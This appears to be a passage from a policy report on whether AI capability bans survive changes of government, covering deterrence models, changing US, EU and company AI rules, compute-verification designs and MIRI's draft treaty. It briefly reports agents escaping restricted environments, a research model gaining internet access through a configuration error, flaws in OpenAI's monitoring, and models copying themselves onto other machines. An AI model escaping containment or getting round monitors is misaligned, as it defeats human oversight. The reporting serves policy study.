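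For a prize worth V a year, the chance of being caught must be at least (V − 3)/(V − 1), which is about 89% if the prize is 20 and 98% if it is 100. A change of government is therefore dangerous for a different reason than in the repeated game. The new government may be as patient as the old one but believe that the technology is worth 20 instead of 5, and inspections designed for the old government would then be far too weak.

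Detection also has to come earlier. Inspectors who discovered a nuclear programme after the first bomb could still help to limit how many more were built, but in this game evidence that arrives after completion is worth nothing. Punishment is still necessary too. If other governments stop an attempt and then return to restraint without punishing it, the government that tried still gets 3 a year and has lost nothing, so no chance of detection below 100% would deter it.

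The model assumes that the advantage starts at once and never fades, that the government knows the odds, and that the violation benefits whoever commits it. The last assumption may not hold for a self-copying weapon, which might harm its maker as much as anyone else. If that reduced the advantage to less than 3 a year, nobody would have a reason to violate the ban deliberately, though a mistake like Morris's could still happen.

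### Many actors over many years

Deterrence will sometimes fail, so a ban also depends on how many actors could violate it. Suppose ten governments, companies or other groups have the ability. Each has a 2% chance of trying in any year, and the others stop 90% of attempts. Over 30 years we should expect six attempts. The chance that none of them succeeds is

(1 − 0.02 × 0.1)^(10 × 30) = 0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

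The 2% is an invented figure, but it isn't extreme. Fuhrmann and Lupu's disputed estimate for members of the NPT was a 1.14% yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons. The result depends heavily on the number of actors and on how many attempts they can stop:

| Actors able to try | No success in 30 years if others stop 90% | No success in 30 years if others stop 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 99% |
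| 10 | 55% | 94% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 55% |

Easy copying threatens a ban mainly because it increases the number of actors who could break it. A tenfold increase in actors cancels out a tenfold improvement in stopping each one. Imperfect inspections might control a technology for decades if only two governments could develop it, but the same inspections would almost certainly fail against a hundred groups.

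The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that the risks are constant, and that a single success ends the ban. Real risks could be lower, because failed attempts may discourage others or teach governments how to stop the next one. They could also be higher. AISI notes that the cost of developing a given AI capability has fallen quickly, so the number of capable actors would probably grow during the 30 years.

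### Copies still need computers

Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running it requires chips, which software cannot copy. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two specialised processors that cost $5–8 an hour to rent, as well as electricity and a computer that stays switched on. A ban on unlicensed use of large numbers of advanced chips might therefore hold where a ban on copies failed, much as controls on uranium matter more than controls on bomb designs. It would depend on governments being able to monitor the chips.

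Scarce hardware also limits how fast copies can spread. Few computers on the internet have the necessary chips, and their owners may notice that someone else is using them. The number of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. At the larger Qwen model's success rates of 6–19%, a copy would have to attack about 5 to 17 suitable computers for each new copy. But each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make in the Palisade experiment, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder.

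Control of hardware would change the game as well, because governments could then end a violation after it had succeeded. Take the prize of 20 a year and a government with δ = 0.9. Measured against mutual arming, restraint is worth an extra 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20. If other governments have a chance r each year of shutting the violation down, its success is worth an extra

19/(1 − 0.9(1 − r))

When r is zero, this is 190, and the chance of being caught beforehand must be 89%, as before. When r is 50%, it falls to about 35, and the required chance falls to 42%. Patience helps again, because a patient government cares more about the years after the shutdown.

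The reply is weaker for small models. In the Palisade tests, the 27-billion-parameter model succeeded more often than the 122-billion-parameter model, and it needed only one chip, which rents for $1–2 an hour. Air and colleagues think that models of this size already fit on the best consumer hardware. Governments could not treat every gaming computer like a uranium plant, and many advanced chips are already privately owned.

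A ban on inputs therefore works best against systems that need thousands of chips to train or to run. It protects only until a smaller model has the same capability. Governments would then have to lower the limit and regulate many more people, or accept that the capability had spread. Each time they lowered the limit, they would need support from whoever was then in office.

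## How early restrictions on AI fared when governments and company policies changed

Limits on advanced AI date only from the early 2020s, and governments and companies have already repealed, postponed or rewritten many of them. Most are reporting requirements or pledges to take care. Export controls on chips and companies' promises to stop their own work under certain conditions come closest to capability bans, but no limit prohibits everyone from developing a kind of AI system in the way the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) prohibits everyone from developing biological weapons.

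| Measure | Kind of rule | Legal form | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order, October 2023 | Duty to report | Executive order | Revoked January 2025 |
| Licences for chips sold to Chinese-owned firms abroad, November 2023 | Limit on others' capability | Agency regulation | In force, after a year of doubt |
| Worldwide chip-export rule, January 2025 | Limit on others' capability | Agency regulation | Withdrawn May 2025 |
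| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Conditional capability ban on itself | Company policy | Dropped February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Bans on some practices; duties on developers | Statute | In force; some duties postponed |
| Illinois law on AI therapy, 2025 | Ban on a use | Statute | In force |
| California and New York frontier laws, 2025 | Duties to publish and report | Statute | California's in force; New York's starts January 2027 |
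| White House accord, September 2026 | Pledge | Voluntary | First deadlines at the end of December |
| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Pledge to talk | Political understanding | No limits agreed |

### Executive orders and chip exports

Joe Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they were training very large models and to share their safety test results, but it did not limit what they could train. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. He had little to dismantle because few if any models had crossed the main threshold by then, and the Commerce Department had not finished the regulation that would have made reporting routine.

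After ending a compulsory duty to report, Trump revived part of the idea for a related risk. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before their release, apparently because of their hacking abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Biden's government issued its worldwide chip-export rule a week before he left office. The rule sorted countries into tiers with different limits on advanced chips. It also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. The change of government was probably the main cause,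 although Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had campaigned against the rule.

The withdrawal also weakened an older restriction, apparently by accident. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries in other countries. The January 2025 rule moved this requirement, for one class of chips, to a different part of the regulations (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*). Once the department stopped enforcing the new rule, it was unclear whether the old requirement still applied.

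As a result, chips may have reached Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia for almost a year, according to the South China Morning Post's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*. One anonymous industry source put the number in the hundreds of thousands. On 31 May 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the requirement still applied. But BIS (2026) also told legitimate data centres that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice.

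Policy on direct chip sales to China has changed repeatedly under a single president. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits, and in July it let them resume. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the restrictions further. It introduced case-by-case review of licences for the more powerful H200, which officials had previously been expected to refuse.

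The January policy's conditions include testing in the United States and checks on customers. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the exporter has to confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely, and the Chinese importer has to vet its own customers. Much of the verification therefore depends on companies that profit from the sale.

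The administration tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States (HeadTopics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). The same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks Chinese officials attribute the latest curbs to divisions within the administration (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). If they are right, restrictions can tighten or loosen without an election, when one group of officials gains influence over another.

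### Companies that promised to pause

In 2023, Anthropic imposed a conditional capability ban on itself by promising to pause training more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. A new version of its policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Dario Amodei was chief executive both when the company made the promise and when it dropped it, so a change of leadership does not explain the decision. Competition explains it better, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers and influence to less careful rivals and has no way to make them pause too. But the new condition makes restraint least likely in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to skimp on safety.

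OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026 for two reasons. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on 7 August it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was about to release (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework, a safety policy it first published in 2023, then required it to slow work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards. A voluntary policy can therefore sometimes constrain a company, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

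OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Other research and product work continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

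Anthropic's pause was also partial. The company said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It had teams of agents attack its own defences, and the agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before resuming on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

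These pauses were short because OpenAI meant them to last only until it had made repairs, so their length doesn't show that the company gave up early. But OpenAI chose the conditions for resuming and judged for itself whether it had met them. It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework by 18 August, eleven days after the framework had slowed Astra. OpenAI said the new version would be broader, but a company that can rewrite its own rule can also weaken it. A later management might want to avoid the extra computing that the new safeguards require. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

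Outsiders could check very little of this. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, each sent one person to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They examined how the company monitors its models but did not check whether it had stopped training. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code and documents, but with an escort and on computers that could not leave the building. OpenAI received their 61-page report, while the public got a summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The company said it had patched the flaws affecting its safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

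AI companies worry that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors, a commercial form of the trade-off between transparency and security. This trade-off also makes it hard for companies to pause together. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A rival that had stopped in response to OpenAI's pause could have waited three weeks without knowing that OpenAI had started again.

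### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned some practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models have had to document them. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model, but doing so cannot recall weights that have already been published.

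Stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were supposed to start on the same day, but an amending law took effect six days earlier and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Dozens of European companies had asked for a delay, technical standards were late, and politicians worried about falling behind the United States and China. The amending law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

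Ursula von der Leyen led both the Commission that proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the one that proposed the delay. The European Parliament had moved to the right in between, which probably made the delay easier to pass. Duties that already applied to general-purpose models stayed in force, while those that had not started were postponed. Companies may fight hardest against costs they have not yet paid, and fewer people have an interest in defending a rule before anyone has had to comply with it. One law is not enough evidence to establish this.

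California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. An earlier California bill was closer to a capability ban. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed it. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on disclosure and reporting.

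Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy by AI and therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions. The ban applies only to these uses, so the same models remain legal for other purposes.

Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, as he can revoke a predecessor's orders.

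### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The accord is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the results.

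The accord does not limit which capabilities the companies may build. It also creates no government-appointed auditor or standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. An auditor who depends on the company for access and future work may hesitate to report bad news, particularly if a rival auditor would be more lenient.

Officials met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines. The companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The government has not announced a penalty for missing a deadline.

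Five of the six companies had already made voluntary safety promises to the Biden White House in 2023, including one to let outsiders test their models. Voluntary promises may be easy to renew under a new president because they require so little. They may also help companies argue that a law is unnecessary.

### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They held no second round in the eight months before Biden left office, so the talks had stalled before the change of government. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue and create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, with the next discussions due in November (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

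Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the United States and China could share reports of AI incidents through their planned channel, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thought the channel would last longer if it protected sensitive information well (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). California already requires incident reports, but they go to the state, not the federal government. Biden's 2023 order had required large developers to give the federal government information, and its repeal left less of a basis for a federal reporting rule.

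Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. Afterward, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The agreement would restrict how AI is used, and the two governments have announced no way to check compliance. Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so at least this idea has outlasted one change of president.

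Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump has about two years left in office, and if good relations do depend on the two of them, the dialogue may be hard to sustain after he leaves. At the same summit he opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety.

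### Do laws last longer than executive acts?

This record is only weak evidence that laws last longer than executive acts. Trump ended two of Biden's executive measures within four months, while the European, Californian and New York laws are all still law. But if two of those five measures were bound to end and legal form made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 10 chance that both would be the executive ones. The chance rises to 1 in 5 if we include the November 2023 chip licence, an executive measure that has survived a change of party.

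The laws have also been through much less political change. Newsom, who signed California's law, is still governor, and New York's law has not taken effect. Of the three, only the European law has been through a change in the makeup of its legislature, and the new legislature postponed many of the law's duties. Colorado's legislature also postponed that state's AI law in 2025, while the governor who had signed it was still in office.

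Politicians may pass laws mainly on matters that already have wide support, much as presidents may choose treaties for promises they intend to keep. The two measures that Trump ended were controversial, and Biden's government issued one of them after losing an election. Lobbying and competition affected every legal form, contributing to the European delay, the withdrawal of the chip rule and the end of Anthropic's promise.

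Legal form affects how quickly a restriction can end. Trump needed one day to revoke Biden's order, while the European Union took about eight months to postpone part of its law. Congress rejected two attempts to override state laws. A slower process gives supporters of a restriction time to organise, but this matters less if the technology changes within the same few months. California's law will come under a new governor in January 2027, when Newsom leaves office.

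## Designs and tests for verifying a limit on AI

The compute thresholds in American and European rules have relied on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither government had set up an independent way to check those figures. Governments that limited AI by treaty would want more than a rival's word, partly because the rival's next government might be less honest than the one that signed.

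Most verification proposals focus on AI chips. A leading developer needs thousands of them, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Inspectors can also count chips, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

### What inspectors could check

The simplest check is an inventory of advanced chips. Governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory and track it until it is destroyed. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. The millions of chips already sold are harder to inventory because inspectors would have to find them first.

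A chip could also help prove its location. A server sends it a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, because another device could then reply in its place.

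Large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect, but power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling. Cloud companies already keep more detailed records for billing, and software that analyses such records has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when users were not trying to fool it. Even without evasion, if one job in a hundred were a training run and the software were wrong 5% of the time in either direction, about five alarms in six would be false.

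Other checks depend on people. Staff can report violations or reveal them in interviews, and foreign intelligence agencies can look for them without the government's help.

### One training run from declaration to finding

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions: whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work obeyed the rule, whether the same data centre did any other large job, and whether there are large groups of chips that nobody declared. A cheater would exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering, so getting better at answering the others does little good.

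Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and a company declares a run of 8 × 10²⁴. (These figures are invented.) The run will use 4,000 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 58 days. The company keeps its code, its training data and copies of the model saved during training. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, which will no longer match if the company later changes the file.

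To check that the company did this work, inspectors divide the run into 1,000 segments and repeat 30 chosen at random. They use computers that both sides guard, so the inspectors can trust the machines and the company can control what information leaves the room. The inspectors would have a 96% chance of choosing at least one false segment if 10% of the segments were false, but only a 26% chance if 1% were. A dishonest company might also invent records that pass a simple repetition, and researchers are still working on tests to catch this.

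If the records are genuine, the inspectors can add up the operations and confirm that the run was under the limit. They then account for the rest of the data centre. Its 10,000 chips provided 580,000 chip-days over the 58 days:

unexplained chip-days = 580,000 − 232,000 (the declared run) − 300,000 (other declared work) = 48,000

The unexplained chips may have been idle. If they were all secretly training the same model, they added about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and the total was still just under the limit. But the same gap over a year could supply slightly more than 10²⁵ operations, enough for an illegal run, so the inspectors have to add up the gaps over time.

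Power meters might show whether the chips were idle, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* that meters alone are weak evidence. They took measurements on NVIDIA's A100, an older AI chip. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work larger than the machines' whole declared capacity. When inspectors could also repeat the declared work under strict conditions, the amount that could stay hidden fell to about 6%.

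At the data centre in the example, 6% of capacity would supply about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, which is below the limit. At a data centre ten times as large, 6% would supply more than seven times the limit. Nuclear accountants have the same difficulty of scale at large plutonium plants.

Finally, the inspectors have to consider whether the country has chips outside the declared data centre. Meters inside the data centre can't detect those chips, so the inspectors rely on the chip register, whistleblowers and intelligence.

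Inspectors will judge how likely it is that a data centre is breaking the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest that, if the evidence is unclear, inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and perhaps demand that the data centre pause. All this has to happen before the training run ends, because the company could then copy the finished model.

### The six layers

Mauricio Baker, who also wrote the 2023 study of nuclear inspections, led this work at the RAND research institute. He and his colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and grouped the possible checks into six layers. In principle, any one layer could be enough to answer all four questions.

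| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and sign what they run | Early versions exist | Probably not secure against a government |
| Network taps | Added devices sample the data passing between chips | Needs research | The best versions need redesigned equipment |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power and other signals; secure computers repeat declared work | Needs research | Wide margins of error |
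| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Could start soon | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the results |

The technical layers could be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, but precise checks might need one device per chip, or millions in total. By comparison, they mention research grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one leading family of designs, with another $2–10 million expected for related work.

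The three layers that depend on people cost less because large projects are hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 100 people had an independent 2% chance of reporting a violation, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With ten people, the chance would be 18%. In practice, the chances are not independent, since one threat can silence a whole team. Secret projects may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

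Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every method of evasion they identified. That is encouraging, but nobody had built or attacked most of the designs they assessed. They expect the technical layers to remain vulnerable until researchers solve a long list of problems.

### What works now and what is still a proposal

Ansari sorted 20 hardware measures by how close they are to use. Governments could already use cloud companies' records, power meters, export controls and physical inspections. Chip registers and location checks need more engineering but no new science. Chips that reliably count their own operations, and mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model, still need research. Nobody has a prototype of a system in which several governments must each approve a training run before it can start.

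The measures most important to a treaty are therefore among the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant counters, and four more years to spread them widely. If work had begun in April 2026, the new chips would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. At least one American presidential election, and possibly two, would come first, so a later government might have to use chips that an earlier one ordered.

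Some parts of a verification system have worked in small trials. The UK AI Security Institute used chip security features in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy organisation, to test a model without exposing confidential information. On NVIDIA's H100 chips, however, those features protected work on only one chip at a time, while large training runs use thousands together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the electric current supplied to the chips, which is a finer signal than a building's power use.

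Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments in a hurry could use inspectors in place of unfinished technology. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. They studied how to locate chips, show that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirm that a safety test used the right model. Most of the methods they considered needed years of research, but they thought verification was probably feasible even at short notice if governments allowed enough access.

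One of the more practical ideas is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. They could still run a model that answers users' questions, since sending text requires little data, but could not easily join a much larger training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Developers are learning to train models over slow connections, though. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

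Inspections are the fastest form of verification to set up and the easiest to end, since a new government can expel inspectors in a day. It cannot quickly replace millions of chips that have monitoring built in. But built-in monitoring also has a political weakness, particularly if it lets foreigners switch the chips off. Few countries would accept that, and those that did would have a strong reason to make their own chips.

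### MIRI's draft treaty

The fullest proposal for a lasting ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI. They define superintelligence as AI that is much better than people at every mental task. They think it would probably escape human control and could cause human extinction, so they want governments to stop its development until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades.

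The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a ban on post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ operations. These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum.

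Governments would also gather AI chips into monitored facilities. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its executive council, and other countries could join. Members would control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, impose sanctions on violators, and, if necessary, disrupt a project themselves.

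*Article II* of an earlier version, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence. This is useful because inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended, whereas under the Biological Weapons Convention they often would.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They also accept that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and create powers that authoritarian governments could abuse. A new leader who thought superintelligence unlikely, or easy to control, would see those drawbacks and little benefit.

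### How a compute threshold loses its force

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, a model that once took C operations takes C/rᵗ after t years. For a model that took 10²⁶ operations:

| Years later | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
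| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

At the threefold rate, such a model would fit under the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations after a little over four years, and at the sixfold rate after about two and a half. The 16 chips that anyone could keep can do roughly 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, so they could train such a model within a year once 5.6 years had passed at the threefold rate, or 3.5 at the sixfold rate.

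These rates are uncertain. Scher and colleagues take the threefold figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their plausible range was five to fourteen months, or a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement a year. After three years, matching the model that took 10²⁶ operations could therefore require between about 7 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²⁵. The sixfold rate is slightly above that range, but AI systems that do research themselves might speed up progress.

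Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that one invention, the transformer design behind most language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Past rates may not continue under a ban, which might slow progress by making large experiments illegal. The rates are also based on how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the models are.

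Measuring training computation misses some sources of capability. Developers can improve a finished model with a little further training, use a large model to teach a smaller one, or give a model more computing time when it answers. MIRI's separate limit on post-training only partly covers these methods.

A treaty therefore needs a body that can tighten the threshold quickly. If efficiency improves threefold a year and governments review the threshold every five years, as they do the NPT, it becomes 243 times weaker between reviews. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold, but Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for doing so automatically.

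If every reduction in the limit needs the consent of all the leading governments, one new government that opposes the ban can weaken it by withholding consent, without withdrawing from the treaty or breaking any rule. Negotiators could instead write yearly reductions into the treaty and require a vote to stop them. But an automatic schedule might tighten the limit faster than the danger justified, and the limit would eventually cover ordinary computers.

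Scher and colleagues want to restrict research to prevent this erosion. Baker and colleagues doubt that governments can keep a given capability out of reach forever, and see verification as a way to learn what the newest systems can do and prepare defences before those systems spread. If Baker and colleagues are right, a threshold that works for five years may be enough, though it might not be if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes.

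### The draft under a hostile successor

Suppose the treaty has been in force for ten years when one of its two leading members elects or installs a government that wants superintelligence.

Gathering the chips into a few places would help other countries notice a violation, since the new government would have to expel inspectors or disable their equipment. But that government would also inherit large, working data centres. At the rate used earlier, 100,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials thought Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

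Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. They say a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. South Africa's experience favours the stricter option, since the ANC inherited no bombs. But South Africa gave up weapons it hardly needed, while businesses worldwide depend on AI chips.

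The limits on research would be easy to repeal, but their effects might last longer. The draft forbids work that would make general AI more capable or verification harder, but allows specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work. After ten years, many would have retired or moved to other fields, and the new government would need time to train replacements. But published papers and old models would still exist, and capable AI assistants might too.

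Research limits are also the hardest part to verify, because people can develop ideas without a data centre. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. A hostile government could stop the interviews and intimidate the whistleblowers. That would leave foreign intelligence, which the government could not easily stop but could dispute.

The draft allows withdrawal but tries to stop a departing country from keeping the capability. The country would have to help disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment or place them under outside control. If it later pursued superintelligence, other members could still act against it. This is much stricter than the NPT, which North Korea left with its reactor and plutonium plant intact. A government that wants superintelligence would be unlikely to disarm on its way out, so the clause would depend on what the other members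 were willing to do.

MIRI argues that the ban could work without every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could hold back the rest. This is a reasonable answer to a small country that refuses to join, but it does not help if the US or Chinese government opposes the ban, because the coalition would lose one of its two leaders and might have to threaten a nuclear power.

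The rule for ending the ban is another weakness. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift it once AI safety research has a record of success over several years and experts agree that the methods work. A new government could appoint its own experts and announce that these conditions had been met. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier version, says that its drafters are not experts in international law and offers the text as an illustration. Professional negotiators would probably define the conditions more precisely.

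### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They could not agree, and that year's treaty left underground tests legal. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses this history to argue that better technology will not settle how much verification is enough for AI. Politicians decide what chance of missing a violation they will accept, even when scientists can estimate that chance.

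Daley mainly argues that familiar verification problems make one another worse. A government fears that monitors will learn its secrets, so it restricts what they can see. The missing information leaves doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the treaty in other countries use that doubt to demand more access. More access increases the fear of spying. AI adds to this because it can find patterns in harmless-looking data. Records of when chips are busy might reveal how quickly a country could begin a military project, and a rival could store those records until it had better tools to analyse them.

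A change of government could start this cycle without any new evidence. A leader who dislikes a treaty can say its verification was never adequate, because some method of cheating will always be possible.

The best technical reply is to limit what inspectors learn. In the example above, they might receive only a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could examine secret files and then have its memory wiped. Daley supports this approach and proposes a test he calls filterability, which requires that the inspected country be able to confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He considers it unproven that any system could pass this test against a government.

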